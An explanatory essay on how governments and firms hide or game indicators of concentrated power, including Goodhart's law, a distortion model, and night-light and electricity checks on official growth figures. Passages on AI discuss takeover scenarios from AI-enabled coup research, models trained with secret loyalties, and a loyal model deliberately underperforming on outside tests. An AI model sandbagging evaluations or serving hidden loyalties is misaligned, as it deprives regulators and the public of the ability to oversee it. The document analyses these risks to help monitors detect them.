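# How governments and firms hide or game the indicators of concentrated power, and how to detect it

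## What indicators of concentrated power are and why they attract manipulation

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters for many others and nobody can effectively check or remove them. No instrument measures this directly, so people have to judge how concentrated power is in a country or company from indicators such as election results, votes in parliament, budgets, growth figures, and a firm's reports on what its AI systems can do. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can act as a proxy for something people cannot measure directly. For power, a single fact can also be an indicator, such as whether the highest court has ruled against the president in the past ten years.

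Governments and firms produce most indicators of their own power, or influence the people who do, so they can shape the evidence before anyone else sees it.

### Power, watched actors and monitors

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Power is hard to measure largely because, while nobody resists, a leader who would win a contest looks much the same from outside as one who would lose it.

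The watched actor is the government, agency, firm or leader whose power an indicator tracks. The monitor is anyone who uses the indicator to judge that actor, such as a journalist, watchdog, court, parliament or foreign government.

Among states, Venezuela is one example. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the researcher Tom Davidson says the country was a fairly healthy democracy in the 1970s, then had a leader openly committed to removing the checks on him, and eventually became an authoritarian state. Here the watched actor is the president and his government, the indicators include vote shares and court rulings, and a typical monitor is a foreign election observer. Davidson also cites Hungary, where elected leaders removed checks in many small steps, few of them shocking on their own. A monitor who looks only for one unmistakable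 event may therefore notice such a change too late.

The other example is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Power would be concentrated there if a handful of executives controlled systems much stronger than anyone else's and no board, regulator or workforce could stop them. Possible indicators are the models' test scores, the company's purchases of computing hardware, and the number of people inside who can use its unreleased models. The monitor might be a regulator or a reporter.

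Indicators of concentrated power often blur the difference between having a great deal of something and being beyond anyone's control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish lasting disempowerment, because the outcome depends on accountability, institutional constraints, and whether people can contest decisions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one expert called the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fairly conclusive evidence of centralisation. Investors set that share by trading, so no single company can easily falsify it. But it mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and it does not show whether a court or legislature can still overrule those companies.

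### The argument that AI could let a few people rule alone

Rulers depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, delay it, strike, or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examines what happens if rulers no longer need these people. If AI systems and robots could do all of their work, and had been trained by their makers to obey one person, that person would need nobody's consent to rule. Machines could replace strikers, and the ruler could even discard the allies who had helped him to power.

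Davidson, a researcher on the Forethought report, argues that the decisive change comes when AI fully replaces soldiers and officials. While AI only helps them work faster, a leader still depends on them. Stead and Hobbs extend the argument to companies, where chief executives have needed the support of a board and senior colleagues.

Forethought describes three ways an AI-enabled coup could happen. Leaders could openly demand AI systems that obey them personally. Someone, most probably an executive at a leading AI company, could build in a secret loyalty that the systems reveal only when it matters. Or a few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Forethought stresses that all three depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when its report came out. According to the podcast's host,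 Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup within thirty years at about 10 per cent, against perhaps 2 per cent without AI. This is a considered guess, and there is no record of such events to check it against.

*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists several serious reasons for doubt. Useful capabilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling. The feedback from AI improving AI may be weak enough for rivals to catch up. Commercial competition may put strong models in many hands. And people who hold power now, including voters, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on. This last reason is the most reassuring, but it holds only if the indicators work. Much of this literature also comes from a small circle. Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report, and Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments, so agreement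 among the three works is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate inquiries would be.

Davidson would watch how good AI has become at AI research, since progress there could suddenly speed up everything else. Forethought wants developers to share information on what their models can do, on their model specs (the documents that set out how a model should behave), and on how they use their computing power. It also counts competitors, noting that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. Stead and Hobbs look at hardware. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

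Outsiders can estimate chip sales, but nearly everything else on the list is at first known only to the company, including how capable its unreleased models are and how it uses its computers.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists noticed decades ago that measures become unreliable when people act on them. In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Each country chose the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the quantities that the central banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse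 once pressure is placed upon it ...".

In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation, that others made famous. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to McIntyre (2000), she was following Keith Hoskin, who had shown in 1996 how widely the idea applied. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of failure that people now group under the name.

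In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell, drawing on the study of social programmes, wrote that the more a society relies on a quantitative social indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, Chicago took elaborate precautions when counting votes and very few when taking the census, yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and office, so people had always tried to corrupt them, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

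The two laws describe different problems, and a monitor has to look for both. In Goodhart's case, the figures for money could be accurate and still stop predicting inflation. Campbell also had in mind false records, such as those of police forces that failed to record complaints in order to raise the proportion of crimes solved. Suppose a government learns that foreign observers count opposition parties. It can invent parties, which somebody may discover, or it can license four compliant ones, which makes the count accurate but useless as a measure of opposition.

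*Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, 2022), from the American defence research organisation CNA, distinguishes measures of effectiveness, which capture the result that matters, from measures of performance, which only correlate with it. Measures of effectiveness are the obvious remedy for manipulation because they are hard to game, but they are also hard to obtain, so analysts settle for measures of performance. The problem is acute for power, because the result that matters is whether the people in charge would leave if the rules required it, and nobody can observe that until they are required to leave.

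### Why indicators of power are worse placed than ordinary measures

Campbell described a school programme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to particular test questions, and an outside evaluator found out. This ordinary gaming had limits because the evaluator did not work for the contractors, who risked little worse than a scandal and a lost contract. When an indicator measures power, the evaluator is often not independent, and those being measured often have more to lose.

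The actor being watched often produces the data. A government runs the statistical office, usually appoints the election commission, and writes the budget. A frontier developer tests its own models and largely decides which outsiders may test them. Stumborg and colleagues advise analysts to use data that the organisation under study did not generate. This is sound advice, but such data may not exist for an unreleased model or a security ministry.

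Those being measured can also punish the people who produce the figures. A hospital manager who dislikes an auditor's figures can complain, but a ruler can have the statisticians arrested, as Stalin's government did after the Soviet census of 1937. A company can dismiss or sue the people responsible, which may well be enough. Fear can also make a national total false without anyone at the top asking for a lie, because subordinates guess which number their superiors want and supply it. In Vietnam, for example, senior American officers pressed field commanders to report enemy dead, and in Campbell's account this pressure for a high "body count" helped to corrupt the fighting as well as the figures. When this happens, the government or firm being measured may believe its own false numbers.

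Indicators of concentrated power differ from ordinary performance indicators most in their stakes. A school with poor results loses funds or pupils, but a president who loses an honest election may face trial for what he did in office, and a fine for false reporting will hardly deter him. Executives might face prosecution or the forced break-up of their company. The normal defence against gaming is to make the penalty for cheating larger than the gain, but this fails when the actor would lose as much by being honest as by getting caught.

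Those who monitor power may also have reasons to tolerate manipulation. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result. An allied government or a large lender can have a similar reason to overlook manipulation by a regime it has supported. Manipulation can also make power look greater than it is. A weak ruler has good reason to claim a landslide election victory, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they cannot fail.

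### Five forms of concealment

Watched actors hide or distort the evidence of their power in five main ways.

- Falsifying means publishing a figure or record that the publisher knows to be untrue. From 2007, after Argentina's government had replaced senior staff at the national statistics office, the office published inflation rates far below those that independent economists measured.
- Suppressing means withholding, delaying or redefining a figure without publishing a false one. In August 2023 China's statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment after it had reached a record, and some months later brought it back under a new definition that left out students.
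- Staging oversight means keeping up an election, legislature, court, board or auditor that cannot constrain the watched actor. East German voters could accept or reject a single list of candidates, and the government regularly announced that about 99 per cent had accepted it.
- Classifying means putting a programme or its budget under official secrecy. The United States ran the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates its spy satellites, for some thirty years before admitting in 1992 that the office existed.
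- Staying outside reporting rules means arranging matters so that no duty to disclose applies, often by keeping below a reporting threshold, the size or capability at which the duty begins. An AI developer whose duties begin when it releases a model can keep its strongest model for internal use and report nothing.

Classifying a programme or staying outside a rule is often lawful and often done for good reason. A spy satellite is less useful once its targets know about it, and lawmakers set thresholds to spare small firms. A monitor who treats every secret as a sign of tyranny will usually be wrong. The forms can also occur together, as when a powerless audit committee signs accounts that management has falsified.

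### Where AI enters

Large projects have always involved many people who could reveal them. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that any project needing so many people has to persuade them it is at least acceptable. Forethought similarly observes that somebody would notice a private army long before it was strong enough to fight. If AI did the work, there would be fewer people to persuade and fewer who could inform a monitor. According to Forethought, fully automated AI research would let a small group build ever stronger models with no other human taking part.

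AI could also make some forms of concealment easier. A company's leaders could instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on purpose in outside tests, so that its published score understates what it can do. A head of state could replace an election commission's staff with obedient software, so that the commission still existed but had nobody inside it to object. Hadshar describes lobbying campaigns that AI tailors to each member of Congress. She also raises the possibility that AI advisers will favour the companies that built them. This would directly affect monitors, who increasingly use such tools to read the evidence. She calls such interference with people's understanding the least studied part of the subject, and most of it remains conjecture.

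Hadshar acknowledges that AI might also increase transparency. Forethought expects methods for detecting hidden loyalties to improve along with methods for planting them, but worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the companies they audit.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a company could gain great power with no outward sign. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern the models they use internally, describes how a developer's systems might improve rapidly without the large hardware purchases that outsiders track, and so give no visible warning. This assumes that the improvement comes mostly from better software. But Forethought's scenarios have millions of AI systems running at once, and using them would still require data centres, electricity and a great deal of money.

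## Working out in advance how an indicator could be gamed

An indicator can mislead a monitor by accident, or because the watched actor knows how the monitor will read it. Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) offer a way to tell these cases apart before relying on a figure.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart happens because a measure equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also tends to pick those that errors have raised. Suppose a watchdog scores a hundred countries for the independence of their courts and praises the top ten. Those ten probably do have more independent courts than most, but on average their courts are less independent than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this the easiest variant to beat, because a monitor who knows roughly how large the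 errors are can mark extreme scores down.

That correction works well only while very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm. If enormous errors are more common than enormous real differences, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. Invented figures may well follow this pattern. The figures most governments report are slightly wrong, but a few are wildly wrong, and those few fill the top ranks.

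Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. This can happen because the monitor fitted too simple a rule to too few observations, or because conditions change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Approval ratings can fail in the same way. Between 35 and 65 per cent, a higher rating usually means a more popular leader, but a rating of 97 per cent more probably means that people are afraid to answer honestly.

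In causal Goodhart, the monitor's intervention breaks the link between an indicator and what it is meant to measure. Countries that manage public money well tend to have modern budget laws and accounting systems, so a donor may pay for such laws and systems. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bridges and Woolcock (2022) report that in twenty years of World Bank projects on Malawi's public finances, almost 70 per cent of what the projects measured or aimed for was of this kind, and only 30 per cent concerned how well the institutions worked. Projects claimed success for installing software and training officials. Then in 2013 the "Cashgate" scandal exposed the misappropriation of about 32 million dollars of government money in six months.

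Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator's measure is the goal plus an error. The other party knows the measure and steers towards cases where the error is large and suits its own purposes, so the regulator selects those cases when it picks the high scorers. For example, if election observers judge only the count on polling day, their error comes from ignoring everything that happened earlier, and a ruler who knows this can keep his rivals off the ballot months before.

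This variant matters most for indicators of power. A monitor can estimate noise from past data, but a watched actor changes its behaviour to defeat the indicator, and the past data may come from a time when it had no reason to. The actor can also bring about the other variants on purpose. A government that appears in a dozen international rankings can advertise whichever one happens to flatter it, jail critics until its approval rating climbs into the range where the figure measures fear, or order the statistics office to record a different number.

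Still, other sources of error can be larger than deliberate manipulation. Bridges and Woolcock cite research on how hard many African governments find it to maintain national accounts at all. A poor country may publish a wrong growth figure only because its statistics office has too few trained staff.

### A model of costly distortion

A small model shows when manipulation destroys information and when it does little harm. Let θ be the truth, such as how far courts and parliament constrain a government, and let m be the amount by which the government distorts its report, so that the report is r = θ + m. The government gains β, in loans, votes or prestige, for each extra unit of r. It loses cm²/2 by distorting, where c is higher when lying is more difficult. Because m is squared, the penalty is almost zero for a small exaggeration and grows disproportionately as the exaggeration gets larger.

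The government therefore chooses m to make βr − cm²/2 as large as possible. One more unit of distortion adds β to the gain and cm to the cost, so the government stops when cm = β, which gives m = β/c. The true value of the indicator does not appear in this formula, so a well-constrained government and an unconstrained one distort by the same amount if they face the same gain and cost.

If β/c is the same for everyone, the monitor can recover the true values by subtracting it from every report.

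Reports are harder to compare when some governments can distort them more easily than others. Suppose β is 2 and two governments both report 5. In one, a minister can dismiss the chief statistician at will, so c is 0.5, the distortion is 4 and the true value is 1. In the other, the law protects the statistician, so c is 2, the distortion is 1 and the true value is 4. A monitor who sees only the two reports cannot tell the governments apart.

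The loss grows with the stakes. If the truth and the cost of lying are unrelated, the variance of r is the variance of θ plus β² times the variance of 1/c. The table uses invented numbers, with the variance of θ at 1 and the standard deviation of 1/c at 0.5. The last column instead assumes a correlation of −0.8 between θ and 1/c, so the least constrained governments tend to have the lowest cost of lying.

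| Gain per unit of report (β) | Variance added by distortion | Share of variance in r that reflects the truth | Correlation of r with the truth | The same correlation if the least constrained governments lie most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

When truth and cost are unrelated, a careful monitor should also multiply a report's distance from the average report by the share of variance to estimate how far the truth is from the average truth. If a report is 2 units above the average report, the best estimate is that the truth is 1 unit above the average truth at β = 2, but only 0.4 units above it at β = 4.

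Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, reach this result in a more general setting. They separate an agent's "natural action", which is what it would do if nobody were judging it, from its "gaming ability", which is how easily it can raise its score. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. They also find that showing the score to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. A little-used academic index of press freedom could therefore become a worse guide once lenders begin to use it, even if its method stays the same.

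For power, the last column of the table is the realistic one, because a ruler whom nobody can check can usually also give orders to the people who compile the figures. Once the stakes are high enough, a better report is then evidence that the true situation is worse. Similarly, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) suggests that sellers who buy fake reviews may also be the ones who cut corners on their products.

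### Why a monitor should underreact

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a decision maker grants something, such as a loan or a search ranking, in proportion to data that agents can distort. The more weight she puts on the data, the more agents gain by distorting it, so she partly controls their incentive to do so.

Suppose an evaluator is choosing how much weight to give an indicator and starts with data from before anyone had a reason to game it. In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, these data suggest a weight of 1. Once she announces it, agents start gaming the indicator and the data get worse. She re-estimates and lowers the weight, agents game the indicator less, and the process can eventually settle at about 0.68, the right weight for the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that she would do better by committing to a lower weight, here about 0.59.

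At 0.68, lowering the weight slightly barely reduces her accuracy on the current data, because 0.68 is already the best weight for those data. But a lower weight gives every agent less reason to distort, so the data improve. In this example, by the paper's formula, the average squared error falls from about 0.32 to 0.29. It would be 1 if she either trusted the data naively or ignored them. The gain from underreacting is modest here, but it can be very large when the agents with the lowest true values are also the best at gaming. The paper identifies a limiting case in which the settled weight is almost worthless and the committed weight is almost perfect.

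Keeping to 0.59 will be hard, because the data she then sees will be good enough to justify a weight of about 0.74. A development bank with a published lending formula might manage it. Many separate users cannot, because each gains by using the data fully. Frankel and Kartik expect competing banks and colleges to settle at the higher weight, and investors and newspapers reading a government's growth figures probably will too.

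The result also assumes that the monitor cares only about the truth behind the score. If she cares enough about gaming ability itself, she should instead react more strongly to the score than the settled weight implies. When the paper's measure of how easily agents can manipulate the data is set at 1, and natural action is unrelated to gaming ability, this reversal happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what she wants to know.

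Someone studying concentrated power often wants to know how much a government distorts its statistics. If a government can easily falsify them, nobody inside the state can stop it, and that is evidence about how power is distributed, however the economy is performing. To estimate the size of the distortion, the monitor needs a source other than the official statistics.

In the model, the consequences of lying worsen gradually as the lie grows, whereas real exposure tends to come all at once, as a scandal or a resignation. Real rewards can also jump, for example when a loan depends on reaching a pass mark. Governments whose true scores are just below the mark then have the most to gain from a small lie, so a monitor should look hardest at reported scores just above it.

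### Questions to ask of any indicator

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends "pre-gaming" a metric, which means imagining, before adopting it, how people could cheat it. This resembles the "pre-mortem" that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, in which a team supposes its plan has failed and works out why. Manheim warns that people often do these exercises badly. Stumborg and colleagues similarly advise analysts to wargame a measure, or have a team attack it, before relying on it.

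A monitor should first find out what the watched actor stands to gain from the figure, which is β in the model. If nobody gains anything, even an easily altered figure may be honest. If someone does, five questions cover most of what the model leaves open.

- Who produces it? The answer should name the people who make the first record as well as the office that publishes the total.
- Who can alter it? Manheim asks who is able to change the data, and he counts the administrators of a measure as possible cheats along with the people it measures. Anyone who can change a definition belongs on the list.
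- At what cost? A private instruction to a loyal official costs little. A lie that needs thousands of helpers, or matching lies in other records, costs a great deal.
- Who would notice? Somebody must be able to see the discrepancy and also be free to report it. If everyone who could notice works for the watched actor, the cost of lying stays low.
- What would the actor do instead? Making one kind of cheating expensive may only move the effort elsewhere.

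People can game an indicator without falsifying anything, as Bridges and Woolcock show with a Nigerian health programme supported by the World Bank. The programme paid states for improvement on the sum of six indicators, so front-line staff put more time into the easy ones, such as handing out vitamin supplements, and less into slow work such as increasing contraceptive use. Similarly, a ruler under pressure over ballot-stuffing can switch to disqualifying candidates.

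### A state indicator: the official growth rate

Economic growth is only an indirect measure of power, but rulers use it to justify their hold on office, and a false figure shows whom the statisticians obey. Exaggerating growth can bring large gains, such as cheaper borrowing, a better chance of re-election or, for a provincial governor, promotion.

The national statistics office publishes the growth rate, but it calculates total output from returns sent in by firms, ministries and provinces. A minister can alter the rate by pressuring the head of the office, and a governor can alter it by sending in a return that overstates output, which the office accepts in good faith. Officials can also deliberately understate inflation, which overstates inflation-adjusted growth without changing any record of output.

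Overstating growth for a single year may carry almost no risk, but the exaggeration compounds. If the statistics office reports 5 per cent growth every year when the true rate is 3 per cent, after ten years the reported economy will be about a fifth larger than the real one. Tax receipts, imports and electricity use will then look too small for the reported economy, unless officials falsify them as well.

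Foreign lenders and independent economists could notice a manipulated growth figure if they have something to compare it with. Frey (2021) argues in *Governments Manipulate Data* that governments widely manipulate official figures and that the public tends to disregard the manipulation. He lists data on black markets and satellite measurements of light at night among the evidence governments find hard to control. If such comparisons became embarrassing, a government could delay the figure, change its definition, or pay for useless construction that raises measured output. In the last case, the growth rate would be accurate but a poor guide to how well people live.

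### A company indicator: a published score on a hacking test

Suppose a frontier developer publishes its strongest model's score on a test of breaking into computer systems, and a regulator treats the score as a sign of how much power the company's leaders could use against others. The company may want a high score to impress customers and investors, or a low one to avoid regulators' scrutiny, so the regulator has to ask which audience mattered more to the company when it ran the test.

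The company's own staff usually produce the score. They choose which version of the model to test, what tools it gets, how many attempts it may make and how much computing time each attempt may use. Modest settings lower the score without anyone making a false statement, and the company can defend each choice as reasonable. Overstating the score is harder than understating it, because the model must actually complete the tasks, although it could do so by having seen the answers in training. Once a monitor has ruled out leaked answers, she can therefore give more weight to a success than to a failure, which may only reflect modest settings.

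Once the company releases the model, competent outsiders can repeat the test with better tools and more attempts, so greatly understating its score becomes risky. Before release, perhaps only a few employees could notice, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements or have savings in the company's shares. If outside testing of released models became routine, the company could hold back its strongest model, and every published score would be correct but describe a weaker model.

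## Checking official statistics against independent sources

A monitor can tell little about whether somebody altered an official growth figure by looking at the figure alone. The monitor also needs an independent source, meaning evidence that the government neither produces nor can easily alter, and some reason to expect that source and the official figure to move together.

### The procedure

1. Find a correlate. This is a quantity that rises and falls with the official figure but that the government has little ability, or little reason, to falsify.
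2. Calibrate it. In places or years where the official figures are trustworthy, work out how the two move together, for example how much output rises when a country's lights get 1 per cent brighter.
3. Measure the gap. Apply that relationship to the suspect government and compare the result with what it published.
4. Test the motive. Check whether the gap widens when the government has more to gain from lying, and whether it shrinks for figures that outsiders can verify.

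Most gaps have innocent causes, such as a change in the mix of industries. The fourth step matters because few innocent causes would follow the timing of elections or promotions.

According to a leaked cable reprinted in *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014), Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told American diplomats in 2007 that growth figures were "man-made" and that he judged the economy of Liaoning province by electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so a false figure for cargo or loans would cost somebody money.

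The two series also have to measure the same thing. In October 2011 the American embassy's air monitor in Beijing went off its scale while the city reported "slightly polluted" air. The city was reporting particles of a different size and had moved its monitoring sites, so the discrepancy alone doesn't show that it lied. Wallace says it remains unclear whether anyone altered the readings.

### Night lights and growth in autocracies

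In 2012 the economists Henderson, Storeygard and Weil showed that satellite records of light at night can be used to measure economic growth. Myanmar's reported output had grown much faster than its lights, and they suggested that its rulers might be willing to exaggerate. Martinez (2022) tested this idea in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*

A University of Chicago research centre, the Becker Friedman Institute, summarises his data. They cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and combine output figures from the World Bank, brightness readings from American military weather satellites, and the ratings of political freedom that the organisation Freedom House publishes. His basic equation can be written as

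ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + β ln(lights) + γA + φ(A × ln(lights)) + error,

where A measures how autocratic the country is. The country effect absorbs permanent differences, such as a national taste for bright streets, and the year effect absorbs whatever changes everywhere at once, such as a new satellite. Because output and light are both in logarithms, β is an elasticity, the percentage by which reported output rises when light rises by 1 per cent. The coefficient φ shows how much that elasticity grows as a country becomes more autocratic. If nobody lied, Martinez argues, φ should be zero.

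Martinez found that the same growth in night-time light comes with more reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 per cent more light goes with 0.3 per cent more reported output in democracies and 0.405 per cent more in autocracies. If light tracks true output equally well in both, autocracies report 1.35 times their true growth. Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent appears as 2.7 per cent.

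This is an average, and individual governments may depart from it. A constant multiplier would also make an autocracy report a 2 per cent slump as 2.7 per cent, which no ruler would want.

Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), an earlier version of the study he revised in April 2018, describes the tests of motive in detail. It covers 179 countries up to 2008 and estimates an inflation factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in the most autocratic countries. The estimate evidently depends on the sample and the method, so 15 to 35 per cent is a fairer summary than 35 per cent alone.

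In that version the excess is larger in years when lights suggest that growth was poor, in the year before an election, and in countries without an elected legislature or a constitutional court. It is absent in countries that subscribe to a demanding International Monetary Fund standard on the quality and availability of official statistics, although governments with honest figures may be more willing to subscribe.

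Martinez also used the income limit above which poor countries lose access to grants and cheap loans from the International Development Association, an arm of the World Bank. A country that qualifies could lose aid by looking richer. Among countries that qualified at the start, the excess appeared only after they had passed the limit, when they no longer had that reason to avoid looking richer.

He then split output into its components. The excess shows up in investment and government spending, which statisticians estimate largely from the government's own reports, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, where household surveys or trading partners' records provide some outside check. A monitor can apply the same breakdown to a single country's accounts by working out how much of the reported growth comes from components that an outsider could not verify.

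Official revisions do not remove the excess, and published indices of corruption or transparency do not predict it. The excess is large enough to change growth rankings. Of the twenty economies that grew most between 1992 and 2008 according to official data, Freedom House classed four as free. After Martinez's correction, the top twenty included nine free countries, with Estonia, Latvia and South Korea among the newcomers. China's reported output more than tripled over the period, but its corrected output rose to a little under two and a half times its starting level.

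### Could faulty satellites or different economies explain the gap?

*Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes three faults in the older satellite data. The readings come from six satellites whose sensors differed and wore out. Brightness runs only from 0 to 63, so the data cannot show a city centre getting brighter once it has reached 63. Light also spills over into neighbouring dark areas, which makes towns look larger than they are.

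Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation?*, criticise economists for misunderstanding how coarse the older night-light images are. Many papers treat each reading as covering about one square kilometre, the size of the published grid, but the sensor recorded light from about 25. In one of their examples, the relationship between night lights and children's weight was about one and a half times as strong in the older data as in the newer data.

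Errors like these could make honest governments appear to exaggerate growth. Random error in the light readings biases the estimated elasticity towards zero, and the bias is larger where real changes in light are smaller. Suppose the error has a variance of 1 everywhere, while real light growth has a variance of 4 in fast-changing autocracies and 1.5 in settled democracies. The regression would then recover 80 per cent of the true elasticity in the autocracies and 60 per cent in the democracies. Autocracies would seem to overstate growth by a third even if every government told the truth.

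Martinez partly answers this. He reports that the result holds after accounting for changes of satellite and the upper limit on recorded brightness, and that differences in initial income do not drive it. His evidence from the components of output helps more, because he compares each component with the same lights, and a fault in the lights should distort consumption and exports too.

A harder objection is that economies differ. A government that spends heavily on tanks or dams raises investment and public spending without adding much light at night, and autocracies may do more of this. Martinez found that the mix of industries, the composition of output, urbanisation and access to electricity could not explain the gap. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank paper that uses a newer and better sensor, gives him some support. It estimates that in developing economies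 a 1 per cent change in output goes with a 1.55 per cent change in light, and that this ratio varies only modestly with a country's income and economic structure.

*Convergence of Economic Growth and the Great Recession* (2016) is less encouraging. It reports a correlation of only 0.31 between changes in total light and world economic growth for 1993 to 2013, which would leave about 90 per cent of the variation unexplained. It also warns that estimates from total light can look plausible but be spurious, because they depend strongly on the countries and years included.

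Chiovelli and colleagues corrected the old series and joined it to the newer sensor's readings to make a single series from 1992 to 2023. They used a machine-learning model trained on data from 2013, the only full year that both sensors covered. They checked the combined series against 139 household surveys from 34 African countries, and against censuses and surveys from Mozambique, Indonesia and India. Light was correlated with education, household wealth and other signs of development, both across places and over time, although the match was "far from perfect". The corrections helped most for small areas and made little difference for large ones.

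Because Martinez used national totals, that last finding suggests that blurred images are unlikely to have produced his result, though it does not test whether light relates to output differently in autocracies and democracies. Running his regression on the longer series would be a better test, since it would show whether the gap persists in years that the better sensor covers.

### Why the average says little about one country

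Suppose that an estimate of one country's annual growth from its night lights is typically wrong by 3 percentage points, and that the errors are independent between years and countries. An exaggeration of 0.7 points, Martinez's average when true growth is 2 per cent, can't be detected in a single year. Averaging over ten years reduces the typical error to about 0.95 points, which is still larger than the exaggeration. Averaging over ten years and fifty autocracies reduces it to about 0.13 points, which is small enough to detect an average exaggeration of 0.7.

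On these numbers, a monitor who accused every government with a ten-year gap above 0.7 points would accuse about 23 per cent of the honest ones and miss half of those that exaggerate by the average amount. With a higher threshold, the monitor would accuse fewer honest governments but miss most of those that exaggerate. Lights alone can therefore justify distrusting autocracies' growth figures in general, and perhaps discounting them, but they can rarely prove that a particular government cheated unless it exaggerated grossly for many years.

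Economists have long disagreed about whether China's growth figures are accurate. Martinez lists some who think growth was systematically exaggerated and a similar number who find no manipulation or think it was understated. He sides with the first group, because China combines very high reported growth with one of the largest gaps between reported output and night-time lights.

### Electricity and promotions in Chinese provinces

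Wallace first compared countries and found signs that dictatorships overstate their output. He then compared Chinese provinces, which share a political system and a statistical method but change leaders at different times. He reasoned that officials are most likely to alter the figures that get attention, and to do so when attention matters most. Output growth makes headlines and counts towards promotion, whereas few people notice a province's electricity figures.

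For each province he subtracted growth in electricity from growth in output, allowing for real reasons why the two might diverge. The difference was larger in years when the province's leadership changed, in both annual and quarterly data. A departing leader might exaggerate output to win a promotion, and a new one might do it to look competent.

A constant difference between provinces, such as one having more steelworks, could not produce this pattern. A change in the mix of activity at a handover could, for instance if a new leader favoured projects that use little electricity. As Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* points out, figures that are unreliable at turnovers need not be biased over the long run. An official who inflates this year's growth by shifting some of it from next year's figures has to report less growth next year, unless he inflates the figures again.

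Growth targets can also help reveal manipulation. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are* describes work by Zhang and others, who found that very few provinces report growth just below their target and many report growth just above it. Officials slightly inflating their figures would produce this pattern, but so could governors ordering real construction late in the year to make up a small shortfall.

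Electricity data are an imperfect check on official statistics because officials can falsify them too. In 2012, power industry executives told reporters that local officials had forced plant managers to hide from Beijing that demand was falling, according to the Taipei Times (2012). Unburned coal had meanwhile piled up at China's biggest storage sites, so a monitor could have used coal stocks to test the electricity data. Once officials know that investors watch electricity data, they have a reason to falsify them, as Goodhart's law would predict.

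Energy-saving targets can also make electricity use a less reliable check on growth figures. Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice* reports that provincial leaders sometimes imposed blackouts to meet energy-saving goals by the end of 2010. These would have widened the gap between output and electricity use even if nobody altered the growth figure. China then set a target of using 21 per cent less energy per unit of output by 2015, and a province can move towards such a target by understating its energy use or overstating its output. Electricity use also mainly tracks manufacturing, so it becomes a poorer guide to output as services grow.

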